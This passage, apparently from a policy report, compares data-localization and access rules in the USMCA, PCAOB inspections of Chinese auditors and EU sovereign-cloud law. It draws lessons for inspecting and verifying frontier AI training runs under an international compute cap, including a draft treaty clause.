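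The rule has already changed national law. Swedlove (2020) explains that the agreement gave Canada an extra year to comply because its banking regulator had required companies to keep data in Canada. Canada then removed two localization provisions from its Bank Act, according to ITIF's *USMCA Data and Digital Trade Provisions Status Check* (2021). Mexico, however, proposed localization for payment companies. According to the Wilson Center's *USMCA Data and Digital Trade Provisions Status Check*, Mexican officials reportedly followed the model of Russia, which had localized payment data as part of a plan to replace foreign card companies with a state-backed network.

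ITIF considers the Mexican proposal a breach of article 17.18, but Mexico could have argued otherwise. The chapter's definition of a computing facility excludes the servers of "financial market infrastructures", meaning shared systems for clearing, settling or recording payments and other transactions. A card network is arguably such a system. If so, a rule like India's might be lawful under this article even if the regulator already had perfect access.

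On 1 July 2026, the United States declined to renew the USMCA at its first joint review (Heerman, Sands and Wood, *USMCA fails to renew*, 2026). It now faces a review every year but stays in force until 2036 (Mendoza, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026). Article 17.18 therefore still applies, though a later review could reopen it.

### When access fails in a crisis

Under an access rule, a regulator depends on a company and a foreign government to keep cooperating, and a crisis gives both reasons to stop. The regulator's usual threat is to take away the company's right to do business. That works on Mastercard, which wants more customers, but not on a bankrupt bank, which has no future business to protect. A foreign administrator who works for the creditors may also control the bank's records.

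Article 17.18 limits what the regulator's own state may demand, but it doesn't require the host state to give the regulator access. Article 17.17 forbids members to block other members' financial companies from transferring information. But as worded, it doesn't seem to protect a Canadian bank's transfers out of Canada, because for Canada such a bank is not a company "of another Party". If the Canadian government told a Canadian bank to withhold its records from American regulators, the regulators would have a weak case under either article.

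Responding to a loss of access also takes too long when a bank may collapse over a weekend. The regulator has to notice that access has failed, give the company its chance to fix the problem, and order a move before the company starts copying data. If the company or the host state disputes the order, the case can go to a panel of trade and finance experts.

India's rule does better here. The servers are already in India when trouble starts, and the police can enter the building even if a foreign government objects. Officials still need someone who can decrypt and explain the data, and they have to trust that the company stored all of it. A local copy that the company updates every day would give much of the same protection and keep the foreign copy accessible to other regulators.

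### The clause rewritten for a training run

In the earlier example, Alder, from state A, trains in state B, and state C wants to check the run. A clause modelled on article 17.18 would have to bind B and give access to C as well as to A's regulator. The draft below is illustrative, and its time limits are negotiable.

1. No party shall require a developer to carry out a frontier training run on its territory, so long as its regulator and the verifier have the access described here.
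2. *Logs.* The developer and the data centre's operator shall separately record which chips worked on which job and when. The operator shall also record power use. The developer shall record the size of the model, the amount of data it has trained on, and a digital fingerprint of every saved version. Both shall send copies to the regulator and the verifier each day.
3. *Chips.* Access covers every AI chip at the site, including those not assigned to the run, and every other site that takes part. Inspectors may compare serial numbers and network connections with the records.
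4. *Staff.* The developer and the operator shall each name two people who can run the systems and explain the records. The host state shall not punish them for answering inspectors.
5. *Speed.* The named staff shall answer questions within 24 hours, and inspectors may enter within 48.
6. *Remedy.* If access fails, the developer shall pause the run within 24 hours and has 14 days to restore access.
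7. *Fallback.* If access is still missing after that, the developer may resume only in a jurisdiction where the regulator and the verifier have it.
8. *Host state.* The party on whose territory the run takes place shall admit inspectors, and shall not use its secrecy or data laws to block the records.

The logs leave out the model itself, its training data and the developer's code, which are the things a developer would most fear losing. An inspector can still estimate the size of the run in two independent ways. For a standard language model in which every parameter is in use at each step, training takes roughly

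FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Suppose Alder reports a model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. That comes to 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP. The operator's log, meanwhile, has 100,000 H100s at work for 30 days. At 40% of their peak speed they would have performed about 1.0×10²⁶ FLOP, or twice as much. Alder may have had failed attempts or inefficient software, or it may have trained something it didn't report. C now knows what to ask about.

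Payment records already allow this kind of check, because the payer's bank and the shop's bank each record the same payment. A training run has no customer on the other side to keep a second record, so the draft calls for separate logs from the developer and the operator and lets inspectors see the machines. If Alder owned the data centre, both logs would come from one company and the physical inspection would matter more.

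Access has to extend to chips outside the declared run because an undeclared run would use those chips. The parties would also need to set a minimum site size so that inspections don't extend to every server room. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a site needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents to reach the cap in 90 days. A developer could split a run across several smaller sites, so the minimum should be well below that number, perhaps a tenth of it.

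Article 17.18 doesn't mention staff. A bank that does business in a country usually has staff there whom the regulator can summon, but Alder's engineers in B are subject to B's law and may risk prosecution if they talk to C. Without the protection in item 4, C might have the logs but no one willing to explain them.

"Immediate" access also needs a deadline in hours or days. At a site like New Carlisle, inspectors who had to wait two weeks would miss most of a three-week run, while a 48-hour wait would take up about a tenth of it. With the daily copies, C would notice within a day if B or Alder cut it off, and would still have everything up to the day before, which is more than American regulators could count on in 2008.

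The pause in item 6 is the largest change from the financial rule. A regulator can't ask a bank to stop operating for two weeks during a dispute over its records, because the bank would fail. A training run can stop and later resume from the last saved version, but the pause is still expensive. If a developer writes off New Carlisle's $35 billion over five years, each idle day costs about $19 million, so a verifier could seriously harm the developer by making false complaints. The parties would probably want a panel that could end an unjustified pause within days. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers, but then C couldn't confirm from satellite images that training had stopped.

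Item 7 lets the developer move the run to any jurisdiction with access, following the second footnote to article 17.18. A home state therefore can't use a failure in B as a pretext to bring business to its own data centres. But moving a run is much harder than copying bank records. Alder can send the saved model over a network in hours or days, but it then has to find tens of thousands of free chips somewhere else. If none are free, the run stays paused for longer.

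Copying the USMCA's exceptions into an AI agreement would be dangerous. Its financial chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, and ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) lists the same gap as a flaw in the digital trade chapter. This exclusion would exempt any training run done under a government contract, including a military one. A broad security exception, modeled on the prudential exception, would let B close the site whenever it felt threatened.

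Item 8 closes the gap that article 17.18 leaves on the host state's side, but B can still break its promise. If Alder has already finished training by then, the threat of a pause no longer gives C any leverage. C's remaining leverage would be whatever B and Alder still want from C, such as chips, customers or access to its capital markets.

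## Chinese audit papers and US inspectors

American regulators could accept financial records stored in Canada or Mexico because both countries had agreed to terms linking where records were stored to whether regulators could access them. The US had no such terms with China. From 2009, a Chinese rule kept the audit papers for Chinese companies in China, and for more than a decade American inspectors could not read them there. Inspectors gained access in 2022, although China kept its storage rule.

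### Checking the auditors

A company that sells shares on an American exchange must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. The auditor keeps working papers, which are the notes, calculations and evidence behind its opinion. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Congress included foreign auditors because exempting them would have left "a significant loophole", according to a PCAOB board member's September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*.

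The board's inspectors choose a sample of a firm's audits, read the audit papers and question the staff who did the work. They inspect the auditor, not the company it audited. The board does this in more than 50 jurisdictions, and China was the main jurisdiction that refused.

### What the Chinese rules forbade

China's stock market regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), adopted the rule with the state secrecy administration on 20 October 2009, according to the Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. Mondaq's *Overseas IPOs key issues in the draft archives rules* (2022) describes its terms. Auditors had to store in China any working papers they produced there, and needed approval to send abroad papers that touched on state secrets or vital state interests. Foreign inspectors also needed approval to visit, and either Chinese regulators had to do most of the inspecting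 or the foreign inspectors had to rely on the Chinese regulators' results. Secrecy officials decided what counted as a state secret, as Bloomberg Law's *New Chinese Regulations Reiterating Rules on State Secrets* notes, so accounting firms could not decide for themselves.

The limits on inspection did more to keep US inspectors from the audit papers than the duty to store them in China did, because an inspector allowed into an office in Shanghai could read the papers there. But the storage duty made the limits hard to avoid, since there was usually no second set of papers in New York for US inspectors to demand.

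The accounting firms had to break either American or Chinese law. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting networks for withholding audit papers. The firms said Chinese secrecy law stopped them from handing the papers over, and the SEC hired a specialist in Chinese law to report on which approvals they actually needed. In 2014 an SEC judge ordered a six-month ban on four of the firms. They settled a year later for $500,000 each, before the ban took effect.

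Negotiation achieved little more. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) records a memorandum in 2013 and a pilot inspection programme in 2016. The memorandum covered documents for investigating particular suspected violations and gave no right to regular inspections. Early in the pilot, the board decided China was not allowing enough access, and the talks stalled.

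China then wrote broader barriers into law. Article 177 of its revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, forbids foreign securities regulators from investigating or collecting evidence directly in China. It also forbids anyone from sending documents about securities business out of China without official consent. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers data on any subject. It forbids organisations and people in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business licence.

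Article 36 covers data stored in China, whoever owns them, so a foreign company that moves its records there to satisfy a localization rule brings them under the bar. The article allows requests between governments, which Chinese authorities handle under treaties or on the basis of reciprocity. The bar would also cover the training logs of a model trained in China. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as a "law enforcement body", so a treaty on AI would need to grant approval in advance.

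Some audit papers did leave the mainland in these years. RPC's *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement on inspection of Chinese audit* reports that Hong Kong's audit regulator received its first batch from the Chinese finance ministry in December 2020, under a 2019 memorandum, and completed two investigations using such papers in 2021. The same storage rule applied to Hong Kong and Washington, but Beijing was more willing to approve transfers to Hong Kong.

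### From a coffee fraud to a delisting threat

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented about 2.2 billion yuan (about $310 million) of sales. The case was a weak argument for audit inspections. The auditor had not yet signed off the 2019 accounts, so American inspectors had no finished audit of them to fault, and the auditor said it had found the false transactions itself. But investors had lost a great deal of money, and the Senate passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act the next month. It became law in December 2020.

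The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if, for three years in a row, a foreign government's position prevented the board from fully inspecting the company's audit firm. The count began in 2021, so the first bans could come in 2024.

On 16 December 2021, the PCAOB made its first finding of blocked access, which covered mainland China and Hong Kong (PCAOB 2021). Fifteen firms there had signed audit reports for 191 companies with a worldwide market value of about $1.9 trillion. The Senate had by then passed a bill to bring the bans forward to 2023.

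### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The board signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and the finance ministry on 26 August 2022. Neither side published the text, reportedly at China's request, and they described it differently. Both columns below draw on the Congressional Research Service. The American column also draws on the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement, and the Chinese column on CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), a report by China's state broadcaster.

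| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The board alone decides, without consulting China | The two sides coordinate the inspection plan in advance |
| Working papers | Inspectors see them complete and keep what they need | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and hand them over |
| Interviews | Direct access to all the audit staff | Chinese officials take part and assist |
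| Sensitive data | Inspectors may view everything, some of it without taking copies | Chinese data laws apply, and both sides must agree on use and protection |

The autumn's inspections tested which account was right. A second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), published that December, reported that the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB resets the clock on delisting for China based companies* gave the exact number as 32. The Standard's *US audit inspection of Chinese companies in Hong Kong ends* reported only seven weeks of on-site work, perhaps because the board's nine weeks also cover the testimony it took for separate investigations, which finished on 11 November.

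The inspectors examined eight audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They began with three audits at one firm and two at the other, then added one at each where the firm had done part of the work for another auditor. They added the eighth after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. They deliberately included the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. According to the board, Chinese officials had no say in the selection and learned of it only after the protocol was signed.

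Both descriptions of the protocol were partly right. The board chose its witnesses, and the CSRC arranged for them to appear. Inspectors read thousands of unredacted pages, and Chinese authorities transferred the documents the board asked to keep, one batch halfway through and another at the end. Chinese authorities handled every exchange and, according to the board, withheld nothing.

On 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its finding of blocked access, which reset the three-year count. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, was more guarded, saying in a statement reproduced by CCH (2022) that China had kept to the terms "at least in 2022".

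### What the inspectors found, and where access stands

Nearly all the evidence that access was complete comes from the board, and outsiders can't check its conduct against the protocol because they haven't read it. The inspection results support the board's account, since inspectors would probably have found little to criticize in papers that officials had tidied up beforehand. In May 2023, the board reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

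In November 2023 the board imposed fines totalling $7.9 million. PwC's Hong Kong firm paid $4 million and its mainland firm $3 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. A smaller firm, Shandong Haoxin, paid $750,000 in a case involving a falsified audit report, and four of its staff paid the rest of the total. In March 2024 the board also penalised three partners of KPMG's Chinese firm, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). These cases show that the board could punish Chinese auditors as well as read their papers.

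Inspectors have kept their access since then, though American officials still question it. By September 2025 the board was in its fourth year of inspections and had reported critical findings at every firm it had examined. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no finding of blocked access in effect at the end of 2025. In February 2026 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for a newly appointed board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). In 2022 the Chinese side had insisted that the inspectors work from Hong Kong. In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched an inspection in Shanghai, as China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections*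 (2026) reported.

China gave American inspectors access to audit papers without loosening its rule on where the papers are stored. New rules replaced those of 2009 at the end of March 2023, according to JD Supra (2023). They dropped the requirement that Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections, and they put foreign inspections under cooperation agreements between regulators, but auditors must still store working papers in China. The rules on exports became stricter. The 2009 rule had required approval only for sensitive working papers to leave the country. The draft that Mondaq describes required approval for any working paper, and the final text kept that requirement, which gave Chinese officials more formal control over the papers than before.

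The storage rule gave Chinese regulators little additional oversight, because they already had authority over accounting firms in China. Its main effect was to let them decide which foreigners saw the papers. A related 2015 rule requires a foreign accounting firm that audits a Chinese company for an overseas listing to work with a Chinese firm. That may have brought domestic firms some business, but many of the Chinese firms that audit such companies belong to the same international networks as their foreign competitors.

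### Why China gave way

The PCAOB credits the threat of delisting for its access. Its chair at the time, Erica Williams, said in a statement that access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB, 2022). A regulator has reason to praise the law that strengthened it, but the Congressional Research Service, which had less at stake, also thought the law had probably prompted the agreement.

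The timing supports them. China had signed a memorandum in 2013 and joined a pilot in 2016, when it faced no penalty for refusing access, and neither led to regular inspections. After the count began, the CSRC published the draft that dropped Chinese-led inspections in early April 2022, and that month it began helping the board obtain documents for three new investigations. The protocol followed in August. The threat was also believable because carrying it out would hurt China more than the United States. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, traded on American exchanges, but they made up only about 2.5% of the American market.

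Another explanation is that China agreed because it got acceptable terms on secrecy. It obtained the Hong Kong location, control over the handover of papers and a view-only procedure for sensitive material. The draft rules may give it a further safeguard outside the protocol, since they required a company to get clearance before giving its auditor anything that contained state secrets or "government work secrets", a loose category with no standard marking. The board wouldn't see secrets withheld from the auditor even if it read every page of the working papers. Outsiders can't tell how often companies withhold documents under this rule. China could have asked for similar terms in 2016, however, so secrecy explains the form of the agreement better than its timing.

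Beijing may have agreed to the protocol partly because it had less to protect by 2022. It was steering companies towards listing at home, and on 12 August, two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure probably made the agreement easier to accept, but it can't fully explain it, because the inspectors still went on to examine audits of large state-owned companies. Chinese companies also kept listing in New York. By September 2025, about 70 mainland companies had listed in the United States that year.

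On this evidence, the threat was probably necessary, while the secrecy terms and the departures made it easier to give in. If so, access should become less secure whenever Chinese companies need American investors less, though nobody has tested that yet.

### What would carry over to a training run

State C, the verifier in the earlier example, could probably accept a rule that the records of Alder's run stay in B, the host state. The board managed under such a rule because it could choose what to inspect, read it in full and keep copies of what mattered. The copies are important because if C's inspectors could only look at logs on a screen in B, they would have nothing to re-examine after B ended the arrangement.

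Secrecy review is more dangerous for C. B would reasonably want to remove a customer's identity or a developer's code from the logs, but it could use the same review to remove evidence of an undeclared run. The draft clause modelled on the USMCA forbids B from using its secrecy or data laws to block the required logs. The clause would have to cover export controls too, since rules like those China proposed for AI technology in 2026 might otherwise require a licence to send the logs.

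A reading room abroad could help at the start, when B is unwilling to admit foreigners to its data centres. Hong Kong belongs to China, so it was not neutral ground, though it has its own courts and audit regulator. The Congressional Research Service warned that the arrangement kept inspectors at a distance and that the Data Security Law restricted transfers even from the mainland to Hong Kong. An AI treaty could use a third country instead. But the inspectors would see only written records there, so they would still have to visit the data centre to count the chips.

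The two-layer structure of audit oversight might also be worth copying. Private auditors with offices in B could check Alder's run and keep working papers, and C would inspect the auditors. Fewer foreigners would then need to see Alder's secrets. But Alder would choose and pay its auditor, as companies do now, and the auditor's staff would live under B's law. The serious deficiencies in seven of eight audits suggest that C should be cautious about relying on such auditors.

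Companies can also choose an auditor that is harder to inspect. Most mainland companies that listed in the United States in 2025 used auditors outside China, and the board said it would examine this closely. A developer under a similar regime could look for a lenient auditor or host state, so C would have to approve both.

Sampling works much less well for a cap on training than for audits. The eight audits of 2022 covered about 4% of the 191 companies in the board's earlier count. If inspectors picked 4% of companies at random every year, they would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching a given company within a decade. The board does better than random selection by choosing the riskier audits, and the prospect of a visit can improve the work of firms it hasn't yet reached. But a single large training run can break a cap and may take only weeks, so C would need continuous records from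 every large site.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are also far more sensitive than audit papers about a company's finances, because anyone who copies the weights has the product itself and can run it. Inspectors can estimate the size of a run from logs alone, but they might need the weights to confirm that the logs are true, for example by repeating a short stretch of training from one saved version of the model to the next. B would probably allow that only inside its own data centre, on machines that inspectors can examine but nobody can take data from.

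The penalty is the hardest part to reproduce. C could ban the sale of models whose training it couldn't inspect, and a developer with many customers there would take that seriously. But a military programme has no foreign customers, and a developer that gives its models away would lose little revenue. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to threaten, although it could offer to relax the restrictions in return for access. Reciprocity may be the best substitute between two states that both train frontier models. The CSRC said the audit protocol let each side inspect firms in the other's country, but this was worth little to China because American companies don't list there. In an AI agreement, each side would badly want to see the other's data centres, and each could refuse access to its own if the other did.

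Any such penalty would also have to take effect faster than delisting. Congress shortened the delisting count from three years to two in December 2022, but if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would be about 25 times bigger by the end of a two-year count.

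## Europe's sovereign cloud rules and who gains from them

China's rule on audit papers brought Chinese accounting firms little new business. Europe's cloud rules are a better test of the suspicion that localization mainly entrenches domestic providers, because helping those providers is one of the rules' declared aims. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on its latest proposal sets a target of raising European companies' share of the European cloud market from 15% to 30% by 2035.

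Cloud companies rent out computing power and software over a network. Governments call a cloud "sovereign" if foreign governments can't read what is on it or switch it off, but the EU has no agreed legal definition. Some rules only require servers to be in Europe, while others also restrict who may own the provider, which goes beyond localization.

### SecNumCloud and the fight over a European certificate

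France has the best-known ownership rule. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the SecNumCloud label to cloud services that pass a demanding security audit. Since March 2022 a provider has also had to keep its headquarters and its customers' data in the EU. Shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% each and 39% together. Any company can sell cloud services in France without the label, but the French state must use labelled services for its sensitive data.

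France wanted the same criteria in a certificate for the whole EU. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been working on one since 2019, and drafts from 2022 onwards reserved the highest grade for providers with European headquarters and no foreign control. Italy and Spain supported this restriction. The Netherlands and several smaller, trade-minded states opposed it, as did American cloud companies, which would have lost access to the top grade. A March 2024 draft dropped the ownership criteria, which angered European providers such as OVHcloud, and the EU has still not adopted the certificate.

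The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a draft law published on 3 June 2026, moves the dispute into separate legislation. It creates four "assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. According to Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package*, the criteria include operational autonomy, control, resilience and exposure to foreign jurisdictions. Providers can self-certify for level 1, but for levels 2 to 4 they need an outside audit, which a national authority then reviews. Other member states have 60 days to object, and the Commission settles any remaining disagreement. Each member state must also assess which public services need which level.

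The draft doesn't regulate where anyone trains a model. Its definition of a cloud service covers remote access to an AI system but excludes the system itself and its underlying model. The closest it comes to a training rule is an offer of public computing time for selected frontier AI projects that involve at least three member states.

The European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, notes that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say over the law. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were pressing for it in November. It was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) noted that critics, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory. It would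 not apply until a year after adoption.

### Why American law reaches servers in Europe

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

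The act applies to criminal proceedings, and investigators need a warrant to obtain the content of messages. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law. But the act's own procedure for this covers only foreign customers, and only conflicts with the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, as Britain does. European courts have no part in the decision. According to the European Commission, the act also applies to foreign companies with a sufficient business presence in the United States. A European provider that expands there may therefore bring its European data within reach of US investigators.

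On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement. Carniaux said that Microsoft could not guarantee this, but that it had never happened. His testimony confirms that a contract with a French customer can't override an American court order.

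European officials also worry that the US government could cut off a service. The Commission's assessment cites the case of the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to a service after the United States imposed sanctions. Keeping the servers in Europe doesn't help if the provider must obey the sanctions.

An American court may be able to obtain the rental records and stored logs of a European developer that trains a model on chips rented in Frankfurt from an American cloud company. This gives the United States some insight into European training, but only for criminal investigations, and gives other countries none. If Europe required developers to use a provider immune from foreign law, the United States would lose this access and would have to ask a European government for the records.

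### Who has gained so far

European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to the European Commission, and has stayed there since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 70%. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have about 2% each. European companies' revenue grew strongly over the period, but the market grew much faster.

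France's ownership limits probably did little to stop the decline, though it ended in the year France added them. Few services carry the SecNumCloud label, which mainly affects France's public sector. American providers lead for other reasons, such as scale. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in a single quarter of 2025, while OVHcloud's capital spending for the full financial year was €361 million. Amazon also offers about 200 services, compared with about 80 from OVHcloud, and many customers prefer to buy everything from one supplier.

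American companies have also adapted to the demand for sovereignty. Amazon is investing €7.8 billion in a European cloud that is separate from its other regions and run by EU residents. Others license their software to locally owned companies. In France, Capgemini and Orange own Bleu, which sells Microsoft's services. In Luxembourg, Proximus and LuxConnect own Clarence, which uses Google's technology. Under French policy, such joint ventures can qualify to handle sensitive state data.

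Local ownership gives some protection, because Microsoft can't easily hand over data that only Bleu holds, but Bleu still depends on Microsoft for its software. The interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg made a similar criticism of Delos, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft software for public authorities, and warned that its data might remain subject to the CLOUD Act. Local ownership can also end. The American company Kyndryl planned to buy Solvinity, a Dutch provider whose services support the digital identity system that 16.5 million people use to deal with their government.

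Buyers usually pay extra for these services, although estimates vary:

| Offer | Price compared with an ordinary cloud service |
|---|---|
| Google's sovereign cloud, list price | 10–20% higher |
| Oracle's EU sovereign cloud, list price | 15–30% higher |
| Amazon's European sovereign cloud, six services in January 2026 | 15% higher on average |

European providers told the Commission that sovereignty should not raise their own prices. In tenders that the Commission saw in confidence, price differences ranged from 12% more to 10% less for the same level of sovereign service. If American companies have to charge 15% more for a sovereign version and European ones don't, the rules give European companies a price advantage. So far, any such advantage hasn't been large enough to raise their market share.

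Compliance costs, by contrast, favour large companies, which can spread them over more sales. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed differing national procurement rules for favouring larger companies, "which are often non-EU based". The new law could have a similar effect. The Commission estimates that if audits were mandatory for services above level 1, providers would spend €233 million to €484 million over ten years to qualify about 600 services, or roughly €0.4 million to €0.8 million each. At that rate, OVHcloud would pay €31 million to €65 million to qualify its whole catalogue. Amazon would pay about two and a half times as much but could afford it far more easily.

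An audit that counts in every member state would also save providers from repeating the work. The Commission estimates the saving at €8 million to €25 million per service for a provider active in 5 to 15 countries. That is many times the cost of the audit, but it goes to companies that sell across Europe, which are mostly American. OVHcloud earns 48% of its revenue in France, and almost 90% of the Italian provider Aruba's customers are in Italy. The Commission hopes a common audit will help such companies expand. Its estimates support its own proposal, though, and depend heavily on how many countries each provider enters.

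Economists have better data from privacy law on whether compliance favours large companies, but this evidence is indirect because privacy rules govern what companies do with data, not who owns the servers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy and Market Concentration*, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. A week later, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining relative to others. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, although it lasted longer in advertising.

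China is the clearest example of domestic companies dominating a market behind a legal barrier. Foreign-invested companies may not provide data centre services there directly and have to work through local partners. The six largest cloud providers in China are all Chinese, whereas the top three in Europe are American. China has also blocked many foreign internet services and favoured domestic technology for other reasons, so the data centre rule doesn't fully explain this dominance. But the rule covers the whole market, while SecNumCloud covers only sensitive data in one country's public sector.

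Critics disagree about whether the new European law would move Europe closer to the Chinese result. Peters (2026) attacks it as discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, a statement for the technology trade body CCIA. CCIA's members include Amazon and Google, which stand to lose sales. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) make almost the opposite complaint, that the law would probably preserve the status quo. They expect about 70% of public-sector activities to fall under level 1 and argue that American companies could still qualify for level 2 through "sovereign cloud" arrangements. Level 3 generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could exempt providers from countries it recognises as associated.

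Responses to the Commission's consultation suggest that smaller providers expect to benefit. Among small and medium-sized companies, 88% supported a sovereignty criterion in public purchasing, compared with 31% of large companies, but only 17 small and medium-sized companies and 49 large ones answered.

On this evidence, Europe's sovereignty rules have not entrenched European cloud providers. American companies have kept their market share and now sell sovereign versions of their services at higher prices, while groups such as Orange and Capgemini have become their local partners. A strict rule for levels 3 and 4 could reserve a market for European companies, but Warso and Irion estimate that it would be a small part of public demand. Public bodies would bear much of the cost. The Commission estimates that moving critical applications to sovereign services could cost them €3 billion to €15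 billion.

### What a duty to train in Europe would cost

Neither the draft law nor any other EU rule requires developers to train in Europe. If the EU did make local training a condition of selling a frontier model there, developers would first need enough compute in Europe. The EU has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy.

Whether Europe could host the training runs would depend on the size of the models covered. At the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer would need about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, which European data centres can supply. A run of Grok 4's size needs fifty times as much computing. Europe could perhaps manage one such run by taking chips away from other customers, but it could not manage one for every leading developer. The largest runs also keep growing.

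Winter-Levy and colleagues estimate that a new site takes 24 months to go from project approval to running chips in the United States and 42 months in Germany, the slowest of the ten countries they studied. In their financial model, a year's delay to a 100-megawatt site costs about $550 million. At that rate, the 18-month difference would cost over $800 million for a site of that size and about $9 billion for one with New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts.

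That last figure is crude because the model describes a site smaller than those now used for frontier training, relies mostly on public data, and assumes that customers are waiting to rent the chips. A developer could also choose a faster EU country, such as Finland, which ranks close to the United States in the same model. According to the European Commission, industrial electricity costs about €0.10 per kilowatt-hour in Finland, €0.09 in the United States and €0.28 in Germany.

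The draft law may shorten the delay. Member states would have to designate zones where permits take no more than 12 months, and the Commission expects national fast-track zones and project facilitators to save an average of 14 months. A saving that large would remove most of Germany's disadvantage. But connecting a data centre to the grid takes 7 to 10 years in established hubs such as Frankfurt and Dublin, and developers who want to open sooner have to generate their own power.

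Once a site is running, location matters much less. In the World Bank study *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled trade in computing between 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12% to 20%. Hardware accounts for about 90% of the cost, and companies pay similar prices for it everywhere. At an illustrative $2 per H100-hour, the Grok 4 run would cost about $700 million. A 20% difference would add $140 million, about a quarter of what a year's delay costs even a 100-megawatt site.

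Lokshin's model also includes a "sovereignty premium", an extra cost that buyers attach to computing from countries they distrust. With this premium, several poorer countries that could produce cheaply lose nearly all their potential exports to rich ones. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer, yet it has only 5 megawatts of data centres. Lokshin assumes a level of distrust for each country and doesn't measure it. But because production costs are so close, even modest distrust can decide where customers buy. Distrust of American law among European customers can therefore give European providers some protection without a localization rule.

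A requirement to train in Europe might not benefit those providers anyway. American cloud companies already own or lease much of Europe's new capacity, and a developer could comply by renting from them. Warso and Irion also point out that the draft law's sovereignty criteria leave out hardware. A run in a European-owned data centre would probably still use American-designed chips, which the United States could stop supplying.

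### What the AI Act can demand without a location rule

The EU already regulates frontier models trained abroad. Its 2024 AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. The Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

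Suppose that Alder sells its model in the EU, while its home state A and its host state B are both outside. Alder must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documentation available to the authorities. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models, can demand the following:

| What the AI Office wants to know | What it can demand from Alder | What it can't inspect in state B |
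|---|---|---|
| How big the run was | Records of training compute, training time and energy use | The chips, the power meters and the operator's own logs |
| What the model can do | Access to the model for testing, including source code | Versions that Alder never released |
| Whether Alder trained anything else | Information relevant to models sold in the EU | Chips outside the declared run |

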